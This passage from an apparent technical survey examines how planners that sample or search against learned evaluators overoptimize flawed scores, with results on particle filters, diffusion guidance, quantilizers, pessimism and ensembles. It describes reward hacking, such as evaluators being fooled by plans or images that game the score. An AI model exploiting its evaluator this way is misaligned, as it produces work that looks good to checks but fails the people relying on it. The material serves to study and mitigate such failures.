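A planner could also return the mode of the tilted distribution instead of sampling from it. The mode is the most probable plan, the one with the highest log p(y) + s(y)/T. If a language model is 1,000 times as likely to write one answer as another, the less likely answer can be the mode only if its score is higher by at least 6.9 times the temperature T. The base distribution therefore gives some protection against evaluator errors, while maximizing the score alone gives none.

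The protection disappears when plans are about equally likely. If the running example consists of a million equally likely plans, the mode is a fooling plan at every temperature, because the plans differ only in their scores. Sampling at temperature 5 still returns a fooling plan less than 1% of the time, because the other plans are so numerous that together they hold almost all the probability.

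Samples from a distribution usually fall in its typical set. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips (the mode) is all heads, but its probability is only about 6 × 10⁻²³. A typical sequence has about 60 heads. An error that raises the score of one rare plan can change the mode while hardly affecting the typical set.

This argument for sampling depends on the temperature and on how common the fooling plans are. At temperature 1, fooling plans make up most of the typical set in the running example, so sampling is little better than taking the mode.

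### Outcomes that depend on luck

Conditioning on success can lead to bad decisions even when every score is correct. Suppose a planner chooses between a safe plan that scores 1 and a gamble that scores 10 with probability 1% and −10 otherwise. The gamble's average score is −9.8. But if both plans are equally likely beforehand and the temperature is 1, a planner using exact inference chooses the gamble 99% of the time, because a winning gamble is the most likely explanation for success.

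*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on this approach, warns that such a planner takes very risky actions because it assumes it has more control over events than it does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference, which biases the inferred transitions towards favourable outcomes.

The tutorial's remedy is a form of variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a restricted set of distributions. The planner may change the probabilities of its actions but not the probabilities of their outcomes. In the example, it then weights the gamble by exp(−9.8) and the safe plan by exp(1), so it chooses the gamble about once in 49,000 decisions. The problem arises when the result depends on something the planner doesn't control, such as a slippery floor or another person's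 reply. A language model writing a proof by itself avoids the problem because the planner chooses every step.

### Particle filtering with a process reward model

A particle filter approximates the tilted distribution with a set of partial solutions called particles. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025), a language model writes the next step of each particle and a PRM scores the result. The planner then draws the same number of particles from this set with replacement, with probabilities set by a softmax over the scores. High-scoring particles are usually copied and low-scoring ones usually disappear, but a low-scoring particle can survive by chance. The cycle repeats until every solution is complete.

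Beam search instead keeps the highest scorers at each step, which Puri and colleagues describe as treating the scores as exact. They argue that errors in the PRM affect the mode of the approximate distribution more than its typical set, so sampling should be more robust than search. They present this as an intuition and don't prove it for language models.

They tested the method on 500 competition maths problems and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition. The baselines were best-of-n, a weighted version of best-of-n, and DVTS, a form of beam search that explores several separate subtrees. They left out ordinary beam search, partly because an earlier report had found that DVTS did better with budgets above 16. The table shows the percentage of the 500 problems that each method solved. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of 64 solutions.

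| Language model | Single attempt | Best-of-n | Weighted best-of-n | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 26.8 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 49.9 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen maths, 1.5 billion | 70.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen maths, 7 billion | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The particle filter did best with all four models, although its lead was small with the two trained for maths. On AIME 2024, it solved only one or two more problems than DVTS.

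Puri and colleagues report that the particle filter scales 4 to 16 times better than search. To match the accuracy the particle filter reached with 8 solutions, the search method DVTS needed 32 with the smaller Llama model and 128 with the larger one.

These results show that the particle filter used its budget better, but not that it was more robust to the PRM's errors. It also explores differently from DVTS, and better exploration would raise accuracy even if both methods were equally vulnerable to those errors. Adding known errors to the PRM and comparing the methods' accuracy at equal proxy scores would separate the two explanations. Puri and colleagues tried several PRMs, but only with the particle filter.

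One of the smaller experiments suggests that exploration matters. On 100 of the problems, running several independent groups of 16 particles scaled better than putting all the particles into one filter. Both setups used the same PRM and resampling rule, so the gain probably came from keeping the groups apart.

A particle filter can also amplify an error over many steps. If the PRM doubles a flawed idea's chance of surviving at each of ten steps, the idea's overall odds rise about 1,000-fold. In the extreme case, resampling replaces all N particles with copies of one after each step, and the language model writes N continuations of it. This is equivalent to greedy search with N samples per step. With 16 particles and ten steps, the maximum density ratio is therefore about 1 trillion, the same as for greedy search.

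### Committing too early

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that particle filters do collapse in this way. A PRM's scores for partial solutions of 1,000 tokens were usually higher than the proportion of completions that reached the right answer. A uniform overstatement would do no harm, but the early scores also differed more between particles than the first steps could justify. The filter therefore copied a few particles many times and discarded others that might have succeeded.

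The effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared resampling probabilities, measures this loss of variety. For 32 particles, it is 32 if they all have equal probabilities but only about 1.2 if one has a probability of 90% and the rest share the other 10%.

Entropic particle filtering raises the temperature when the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles. Near the start, the temperature is the number of particles divided by the effective sample size, so an effective sample size of 8 with 32 particles gives a temperature of 4. The adjustment weakens as the solution gets longer and applies only in the first half.

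The table gives average accuracy over budgets of 2 to 32 on two years of the AIME competition, with general-purpose Qwen models.

| Method | 2024, 1.5 billion parameters | 2024, 7 billion | 2025, 1.5 billion | 2025, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7.2% | 20.2% | 3.6% | 15.8% |
| Beam search | 8.4% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 16.2% |
| Particle filter | 9.0% | 21.6% | 4.5% | 19.8% |
| Entropic particle filter | 11.2% | 21.0% | 7.3% | 25.1% |

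The ordinary particle filter beat beam search in three of the four comparisons and lost in the other, so its advantage is less consistent than it appeared in the earlier results. The entropic version clearly improved on the ordinary filter in three of the four.

Early commitment did more harm when solutions were longer. With a newer Qwen model and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per solution, the ordinary filter solved 20.0% of the 2025 problems, the entropic version 18.9% and best-of-n 13.3%. With a limit of about 12,000 tokens, the entropic version solved 38.9%, best-of-n 28.8% and the ordinary filter 26.6%. The ordinary filter also tended to settle on shorter answers.

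Giannone and colleagues also tried looking one step ahead. Before resampling, the language model writes an extra step for each particle, and the planner multiplies the particle's weight by the PRM's score for that step, then discards the step. With the same Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on the 2025 problems from 20.8% to 23.0%.

Because the PRM was the same throughout, these experiments show that a planner can become more accurate just by giving early scores less weight. They don't show that sampling protects against a PRM that consistently favours the same wrong idea. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the effects of overconfidence but can't correct a consistently inaccurate signal. In their tests, the planner also still chose the final answer with the highest PRM score.

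### Small errors over long solutions

An exact value function would make sampling from the tilted distribution easy. The value of a partial solution is the average of exp(s/T) over its possible completions under the base distribution. If the planner chooses each next step with probability proportional to the step's base probability times the value of the partial solution it produces, the finished solutions follow the tilted distribution exactly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of small errors in the value function.

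In one example, a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely, and a string succeeds if it contains no *c*. A correct sampler should use *a* and *b* equally often. If the value function is right except that it overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time.

In a string of 100 letters, this adds only 2.4 a's on average, which is hard to notice. In a string of 10,000, it adds 238, or about 4.8 standard deviations, so the number of a's is usually enough to distinguish the sampler's strings from correct samples. Each value is wrong by at most 10%, but the sampler applies the same bias at every letter. The distance between the sampler's distribution and the correct one grows roughly in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until the two hardly overlap.

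In another example from the same paper, the value function is correct but one step late. It gives every continuation of a partial solution the same value, and distinguishes good steps from bad ones only after the next step. A sampler that only moves forward can't use this delayed information, so it reproduces the base distribution.

The VGB algorithm can use information that arrives late because it can erase earlier steps. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. At each point, the weight for erasing the last step is the value of the current partial solution, and the weight for adding a step is that step's base probability times the value of the result. The walk picks its next move with probability proportional to these weights. In the analysed version, the walk also stays where it is half the time.

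Suppose a partial solution has a value of 0.5, but each of its two equally likely continuations has a value of 0.1. The weight for going back is 0.5 and the two weights for going forward add up to 0.1, so when the walk moves, it goes back 83% of the time. If the continuations also had a value of 0.5, it would go back half the time.

In the long run, the walk then visits each finished solution in proportion to its base probability times exp(s/T), even if the values of partial solutions are wrong. If the value function assigns too high a value to a partial solution, the walk enters it more often but also steps back from it more often, by the same factor, so the error cancels out.

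Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this happens reasonably fast if every value is within a constant factor of the truth and the final scores are exact. For solutions of H steps, a walk needs about H² moves to get close to its long-run behaviour. It may then stop at an unfinished solution, so the planner has to repeat the walk, which brings the total to about H³ moves. They note that a simple change reduces the total to H². Drawing whole solutions and accepting or rejecting them can take a number of tries that grows exponentially with H.

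The guarantee is weaker when the final scores are also inexact and the values are accurate only on average over the target distribution. For all but a fraction δ of the target's solutions, VGB then makes each one at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times less likely than the target does, where H is the number of steps and ε measures the errors. With ten steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 19,200, so the bound ensures that VGB can still return most good solutions but gives little indication of how often it does.

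Backtracking doesn't help if the evaluator overrates a finished plan. In the running example, the final scores are wrong, so an ideal VGB walk at temperature 1 would return a fooling plan 93% of the time. VGB is most useful when complete solutions can be checked reliably and only the guidance along the way is learned.

### Which accuracy matters

The averages in the weaker guarantee are over good solutions, but developers usually train and test value functions on ordinary outputs of the language model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that accuracy on ordinary outputs isn't enough. In a 40-step puzzle with two options per step, for example, all good solutions might start with the same 20 steps. A random attempt starts with those steps about once in a million tries. The value function can therefore be useless after those 20 steps while its average relative error on random attempts is only about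 one in a million, and no planner could then reliably find the best solution from its values. A low mean squared error on the scores isn't enough either, although Huang and colleagues used such a condition to prove their guarantees for choosing among complete answers.

The same paper also shows that beam search can fail even when every value is exact. Suppose one first step leads to a reward of 1/512 whatever follows, while the other leads to a reward of 1 with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise 0. The first option has twice the average reward, so beam search prefers it. In a 20-step version of this problem, a beam of up to 512 partial solutions discards the second option before finding which continuations succeed. Sampling solutions in proportion to their base probability times their reward gives an average reward of at least one third. Sampling can therefore achieve higher rewards than beam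 search even when the evaluator makes no errors.

In experiments on the a, b and c task with a trained value function, VGB followed the target distribution more closely than the forward sampler, and its advantage grew with length. On a harder task, in which a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, or about two standard errors. The variety of test cases was about the same. Most of the improvements required more computation. These tasks have clear success criteria, so they test errors in guidance but not overoptimization of a flawed final score.

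### Comparisons in image generators

Diffusion models allow a more direct comparison of sampling, gradients and search. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps to produce an image. A planner can steer this process with a learned evaluator, such as one that predicts how attractive people will find an image. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) divides current methods into those that generate several candidates and select among them, and those that guide a single image using the evaluator's gradient, which is often more efficient.

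The evaluator can score only a finished image, so most methods guess the final image from a noisy one and score that guess. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that this guess is close to random in the early steps, even on simple two-dimensional problems. Their method builds a tree, completes each branch and passes the final scores back up, combining them by averaging exp(s/T). As the tree grows, the method's samples approach the tilted distribution.

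Each method generated images of a requested class, using a classifier with about 85% accuracy as the evaluator. The table compares the classifier's average log-probability for that class, where 0 means certainty, with FID, a measure of how far the generated images are from real images of the class. All the methods used a million evaluations of the diffusion model.

| Method | Classifier's score (higher is better) | Distance from real images (lower is better) |
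|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | −0.002 | 0.486 |
| Particle filter with gradients | −0.046 | 0.487 |
| Particle filter | −0.102 | 0.313 |
| Diffusion tree sampling | −0.305 | 0.195 |
| Particle filter with gradients and tempering | −0.584 | 0.241 |

The three methods with the highest scores produced the images furthest from real ones. Gradient guidance often created images that the base model would not produce, and the particle filters tended to repeat a narrow range of images. These failures come largely from poor approximation of the target tilted distribution, because a method that sampled it accurately would score lower and produce more realistic images.

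A second experiment used a search version of the tree method, which always follows the branch with the highest combined value. The evaluator predicted an image's aesthetic quality without checking whether it matched the prompt. On 45 prompts naming common animals, the particle filter scored highest at every budget, but its images were visibly overoptimized for every one. The tree search scored lower, but its images still matched the prompts. The particle filter, a sampling method, therefore exploited the evaluator more than the search did, contrary to what the typical-set argument would suggest.

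Jain and colleagues think the averaging protects their search, because a very high score in a region of tiny base probability adds little to a branch's value. This is true only if the score is not too high relative to the temperature. In the running example at temperature 1, the fooling plans would still dominate the average. When Jain and colleagues applied the search to text, they got the best results by passing the maximum up the tree instead of the average, which removes this protection.

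Best-of-n can also exploit image evaluators. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated images from many random starting noises and kept those that a classifier scored highest. The images became easier to classify but less varied as the number of candidates grew. They attribute this partly to searching the whole space of noises, and propose making small changes to one starting noise instead. *MIRA* (2025) proves that staying close to the original noise doesn't keep the distribution of images close to the original distribution, and shows that tiny changes to the noise can produce very different images. Limiting the search may slow exploitation, but it doesn't guarantee that the images stay ordinary.

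More capable evaluators also make errors. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), a search guided by a vision-language model was supposed to produce a clock showing 4:45. It found an image with the text "4:45" written on the clock face, which the evaluator scored highly. The paper describes several remedies, including breaking a question into simpler ones.

*Flash-BoN* (2026) compares images selected by different evaluators. Selecting by ImageReward, a model of human preferences, raised the ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch, and the score then stayed flat. Selecting by two other evaluators raised it to only about 0.6. *Flash-BoN* cites this gap as evidence of overoptimization, although selecting by any score should raise that score most. Stronger evidence is that images selected by ImageReward converged on a narrow style whatever the prompt,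 while those selected by other evaluators were more varied and followed the prompts better.

A KL penalty did not prevent exploitation when developers trained the image generator itself. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty mainly changed how long exploitation took to appear. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, they had similar defects, such as repeated styles and missing backgrounds. Training on several rewards at once delayed these defects and made them less severe, but they could still dominate if training continued long enough.

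## Selection rules designed for a flawed evaluator

Best-of-n makes a plan at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but this limit is a by-product of drawing n candidates. Some selection rules set such a limit deliberately, to restrict the harm an evaluator's errors can do. Others lower scores that are probably wrong.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and samples from what remains. If q is 1%, every plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely, and no other plan can be chosen. Setting q to 100% leaves the base distribution unchanged. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan that the base distribution can produce.

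Jessica Taylor proposed this rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. According to MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer is then a compromise between copying a person and maximizing the score.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let p(y) be a plan's base probability, Q(y) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(y) the harm it does, which is zero or more. Because Q(y) is at most p(y)/q for every plan,

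Σ Q(y) h(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(y) h(y).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the base level. The proof uses no facts about the evaluator, so the bound holds however wrong the scores are.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher average proxy score. A rule with the guarantee can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely, because all the harm might come from that plan, and the expected harm would then exceed the limit. Such a rule scores best by making the top-scoring plans exactly 1/q times as likely. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion of the rule, describes this theorem as more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which developers already pursue with KL penalties.

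In the running example, 1 plan in 1,000 is a fooling plan that scores 10 but is worth −10. The fooling plans are always in the top fraction q, so their share of the output is 0.1% divided by q.

| q | Chance of a fooling plan | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| 3% | 3.3% | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| 1% | 10% | 3.43 | 1.43 |
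| 0.1% | 100% | 10 | −10 |

The peak of about 1.87 is slightly higher than the 1.7 that best-of-n reaches. A planner can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many candidates and picking at random among the best, for example one of the top ten out of 1,000 when q is 1%. Best-of-100 is simpler and has the same maximum density ratio of 100, but needs only a tenth of the draws. Its average true value here is only slightly lower, at 1.32 compared with 1.43 for an exact 1% quantilizer.

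### What a quantilizer gives up

A quantilizer cannot take full advantage of a good evaluator. If every score in the running example were correct, a 1% quantilizer would average 2.67 however much compute it had, while best-of-n would keep improving. If the base distribution produced a brilliant plan once in a million draws, the quantilizer would produce it at most once in 10,000.

The guarantee also holds only relative to the base distribution. If 5% of a language model's programs contain a security hole and the evaluator gives them high scores, every program from a 5% quantilizer could contain one. MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and works poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. For example, 1% of ordinary plans might do enormous damage and another 1% equally enormous good, with the evaluator scoring neither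 effect. These effects cancel out in the base distribution, but a 1% quantilizer could return only the damaging plans.

The limit answers an objection to satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. The objection is that one such plan might be to build a maximizer and let it decide. A quantilizer can choose that plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so it will seldom choose it if the plan is rare enough in that distribution.

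*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which kinds of error the guarantee covers. It defines a plan's true value as its score plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. If the evaluator may overrate plans but never underrates them, the hidden part is never positive, and the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. In the running example, k is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so at q = 1% the guaranteed minimum is 3.43 − 2 = 1.43, which equals the true value in the table.

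The guarantee weakens quickly if the evaluator can also underrate plans. Hidden benefits in some plans can then offset hidden harm in others without changing the base average. If a plan can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 1%. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If the harm is limited but the benefit is not, either copying or maximizing the score gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

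*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, contrasts the quantilizer with a planner that maximizes the score minus a penalty for unusual plans. That planner still settles on a single plan. When plans are continuous, any exact plan has a base probability of zero, so the chosen plan could do unlimited harm without affecting the average harm of the demonstrations. The post also explains that reducing q raises both the average score and the possible hidden loss of k/q, so selection is worthwhile only if some fairly common plans score much better than average.

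Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the reward was how far right the car was, rather than how quickly it reached the finish. In Hopper, the reward was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, rather than how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring fraction of human games, from 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

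Agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize these rewards exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved higher true values. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball than a network that copied all the human games. They clearly beat this network only in Hopper at q = 1%, where they learned from about 38 games. Most of the protection therefore came from copying people, and selecting the top games helped in only one task. The theory had predicted the best results in Video Pinball, the only task where its guarantee applied.

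### Pessimism with a linear weight

Exponential tilting does badly in the running example because a plan's weight grows exponentially with its score. InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm from Huang and colleagues, makes the weight grow linearly. It replaces the KL penalty with one on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, taken over the base distribution. The distribution that maximizes the average score minus β times this penalty is

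π(y) = p(y) × max{0, (s(y) − λ)/β},

where s(y) is the proxy score and λ is the cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. Plans that score at or below λ get no probability, and those above it get a weight proportional to how far they exceed it.

With the linear weight, the average true value in the running example peaks at about 1.0, when β is 0.24 and the cutoff is 0.4. The density ratio of a fooling plan is then six times that of a plan that scores 2, compared with about 3,000 times under exponential tilting at temperature 1. The linear weight is a large improvement over tilting, which averages at most 0.13 at any temperature. It still does worse here than best-of-n or a quantilizer, which use only the ranking.

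The penalty is a form of pessimism because it offsets the evaluator's possible error on the planner's outputs. If ε² is again the evaluator's mean squared error and C is the average density ratio over the planner's outputs, the average error on those outputs is at most √(C × ε²), by the same inequality as for best-of-n. This is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The penalty equals β(C − 1)/2, so apart from a constant, the penalized score is a lower bound on the true value. Maximizing the penalized score therefore gives the highest true value that this bound guarantees.

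Comparing the result with a better policy whose average density ratio is C\* gives

shortfall ≤ √(C\* × ε²) + βC\*/2 + ε²/(2β).

A large β makes the planner too cautious to match the better policy, and a small β leaves it exposed to errors. The bound is smallest when β = √(ε²/C\*), where it equals 2√(C\* × ε²). With C\* = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, for example, the ideal distribution falls short by at most 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

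To sample from this distribution, the planner draws N candidates and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of candidates, accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one accepted. At the best β in the running example, the largest weight is about 40. The planner always accepts a fooling plan but has only a one in six chance of accepting a plan with a score of 2, and it needs about 40 draws on average. For exponential tilting, the number of draws can grow exponentially with the range of scores.

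Accuracy cannot fall below the guaranteed level as N grows, because the target distribution depends on β and not on N. It can still decline toward that level if it starts higher. Once N is large enough for the planner to accept a candidate reliably, more draws mainly make the estimate of λ more precise. In best-of-n, by contrast, n sets both the amount of compute and the strength of selection.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with up to 8,192 candidates per problem on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH) and college questions in maths and chemistry. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy, compared with using the same language model without selection, for a weak reward model (OASST) and a strong one (ArmoRM).

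| Language model and task | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Pessimism prevented the losses with the weak reward model but gave up a clear gain with the strong one for Mistral on GSM8K. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. These results use the best β for each setting but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well as pessimism, as the theory predicts for tasks marked right or wrong. The main practical advantage of pessimism is therefore that it makes extra compute safer, rather than that it achieves a better best result.

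### Tuning how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues keep the flawed scores and try to limit how strongly the planner selects on them. They consider methods with a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence as it increases. They call overoptimization in these methods inference-time reward hacking. The planner should increase the setting only up to the hacking threshold, the point where overoptimization begins.

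Their experiments include two alternatives to best-of-n. Soft best-of-n, the common approximation to exponential tilting, picks one of n candidates at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability. The setting λ, the inverse of the temperature, controls how strongly scores affect the choice. At λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches best-of-n. This allows gentle selection from a large pool, but both n and λ must be tuned.

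Best-of-Poisson has only one setting, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The average number of candidates, μ + 1, can be any value from one upwards, so selection can be stronger than best-of-1 but weaker than best-of-2. If each score is replaced by its percentile in the base distribution, the output is very close to that of exponential tilting. At the same average percentile, the difference in KL divergence is at most about 0.007 nats.

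This makes best-of-Poisson a good substitute for tilting, but no safer than best-of-n. Its maximum density ratio is μ + 1. In the running example, with an average of 30 candidates, it returns a fooling plan 3.0% of the time, the same rate as best-of-30.

HedgeTune is an algorithm for finding the hacking threshold. It needs a set of candidates with both proxy scores and true values, which might come from a stronger language model acting as a judge or from a reward model too expensive for regular use. It converts the proxy scores into percentiles u between 0 and 1, and estimates the true value r(u) at each percentile. Under best-of-n, the chosen candidate's percentile has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so HedgeTune can calculate the average true value for any n without running the planner. The average stops rising where

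∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

A small increase in n moves probability from percentiles below e^(−1/n) to those above it. The equation holds when the true value gained above that threshold equals the true value lost below it. The corresponding condition for soft best-of-n is that the covariance between true value and percentile is zero on average, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. Stronger selection helps as long as this average covariance is positive.

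In one of the paper's examples, true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best outputs are near the 92nd percentile and those at the very top are worthless. The average true value under best-of-n is proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13.

The method relies on a theorem that the average true value, as a function of n, has at most one turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true value, but it is false in that generality. Suppose outputs are worth 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then averages 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the average has two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true value rises to a single peak and then falls as the percentile increases. Even a single turning point may be a minimum, so an engineer should check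 that the setting HedgeTune returns gives a maximum.

The calibration data must also include the rare errors that matter. In the running example, a sample of 100 plans would probably contain no fooling plan, and HedgeTune would then give no stopping point. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten fooling plans.

To test these methods, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small Pythia model, then altered the proxy so that it ranked the best summaries in reverse order. They measured true reward as the chance that the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. When the alteration affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best λ beat best-of-n on true reward by about 10% from roughly 50 candidates onwards.

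A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. Overoptimization was stronger when the proxies had less training data or when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With a suitable λ, soft best-of-n reached the peak gold score and then stayed almost level as n grew. In some runs, any selection lowered the gold score, so it was best to pick a response at random. In others, the gold score fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n.

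### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Pessimism about the whole output distribution makes every rare output harder to select, including good ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead penalizes individual responses that look unfamiliar. It trains a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The predictor should make larger errors on responses unlike those, so the planner subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each response's proxy score. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest adjusted score.

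Training the predictor requires prompts but no correct answers, because the language model generates the responses. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B as the language model and OASST as the reward model, and the predictor's training data came only from GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test problems | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
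|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with caution. This suggests that the reward model helped little there, and that choosing a typical response was safer than choosing a high-scoring one.

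Part of the benefit may come from detecting format errors. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 responses to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and caution moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Caution can easily detect a missing format, but it would protect less against a flawed argument written in the usual style.

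When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best version of caution in the same test. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on ordinary features but led to slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also reproduced unfamiliar features well.

The paper proves that caution improves on best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, under strong assumptions. In general, caution works only if the candidates the evaluator overrates look unusual. For robots planning with world models, novelty scores hardly distinguished failing plans from working ones, and the round-trip check was better at telling them apart.

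### Ensembles of evaluators

An ensemble scores each candidate with several separately trained evaluators. The planner can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If the evaluators make different mistakes, a candidate that one scores too high will usually get a low score from another.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested two rules for selecting with an ensemble, using small Pythia reward models and a larger gold model. One rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other penalizes disagreement among its members. In best-of-n, these rules nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved results by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

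Ensembles don't help with errors that all their members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members often had similar flaws. Ensembles worked better when the members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining each member separately requires much more computation.

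In the running example, the benefit of an ensemble depends on how many errors its evaluators share. If at least one evaluator correctly scores 90% of the fooling plans, taking the lowest score leaves only 1 plan in 10,000 that fools the ensemble. Best-of-n then peaks at about 250 candidates instead of 34, and the peak true value rises from 1.7 to about 2.5. Adding candidates beyond that peak still lowers the true value. If every fooling plan fools all the evaluators, the ensemble doesn't change the results.

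### Data needs and other planners

Several of these rules work without true values, but choosing a setting for them requires true values. Researchers have also tested some of the rules more than others on tasks beyond choosing among finished answers.

| Rule | Use of true values | Tests beyond best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | None for the guarantee, but a good choice of q depends on the base distribution's hidden harm | Imitation of human games, planning with a learned world model |
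| Chi-squared pessimism | Choosing β | Language model training |
| Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson | Required by HedgeTune | Similar softmax resampling in particle filters |
| Caution | None for the predictor, but useful for choosing the size of the penalty | None in the paper |
| Ensemble | Useful for choosing the size of the penalty | Reinforcement learning, CEM with a world model, design optimization |

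Carey provides the world-model case for quantilizers and reports that Mishra and colleagues had independently arrived at the same rule in 2017 but said little about why it worked. The disagreement penalty for CEM on the Wall task was the test of ensembles with a world model.

A quantilizer is hard to extend to step-by-step planning, and MIRI lists repeated decisions among its weaknesses. A planner that samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as the base distribution does. If harm adds up from step to step, total harm stays within ten times the base level. But some harm depends on the combination of steps, as when ten innocuous edits to a program together open a security hole, and the limit is then 10 billion times the base level. Sampling from the top 10% of complete sequences would restore the limit of ten, but the planner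 would have to generate and score whole plans and would lose the efficiency of searching step by step.

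## Whether a capable planner would exploit its own evaluator

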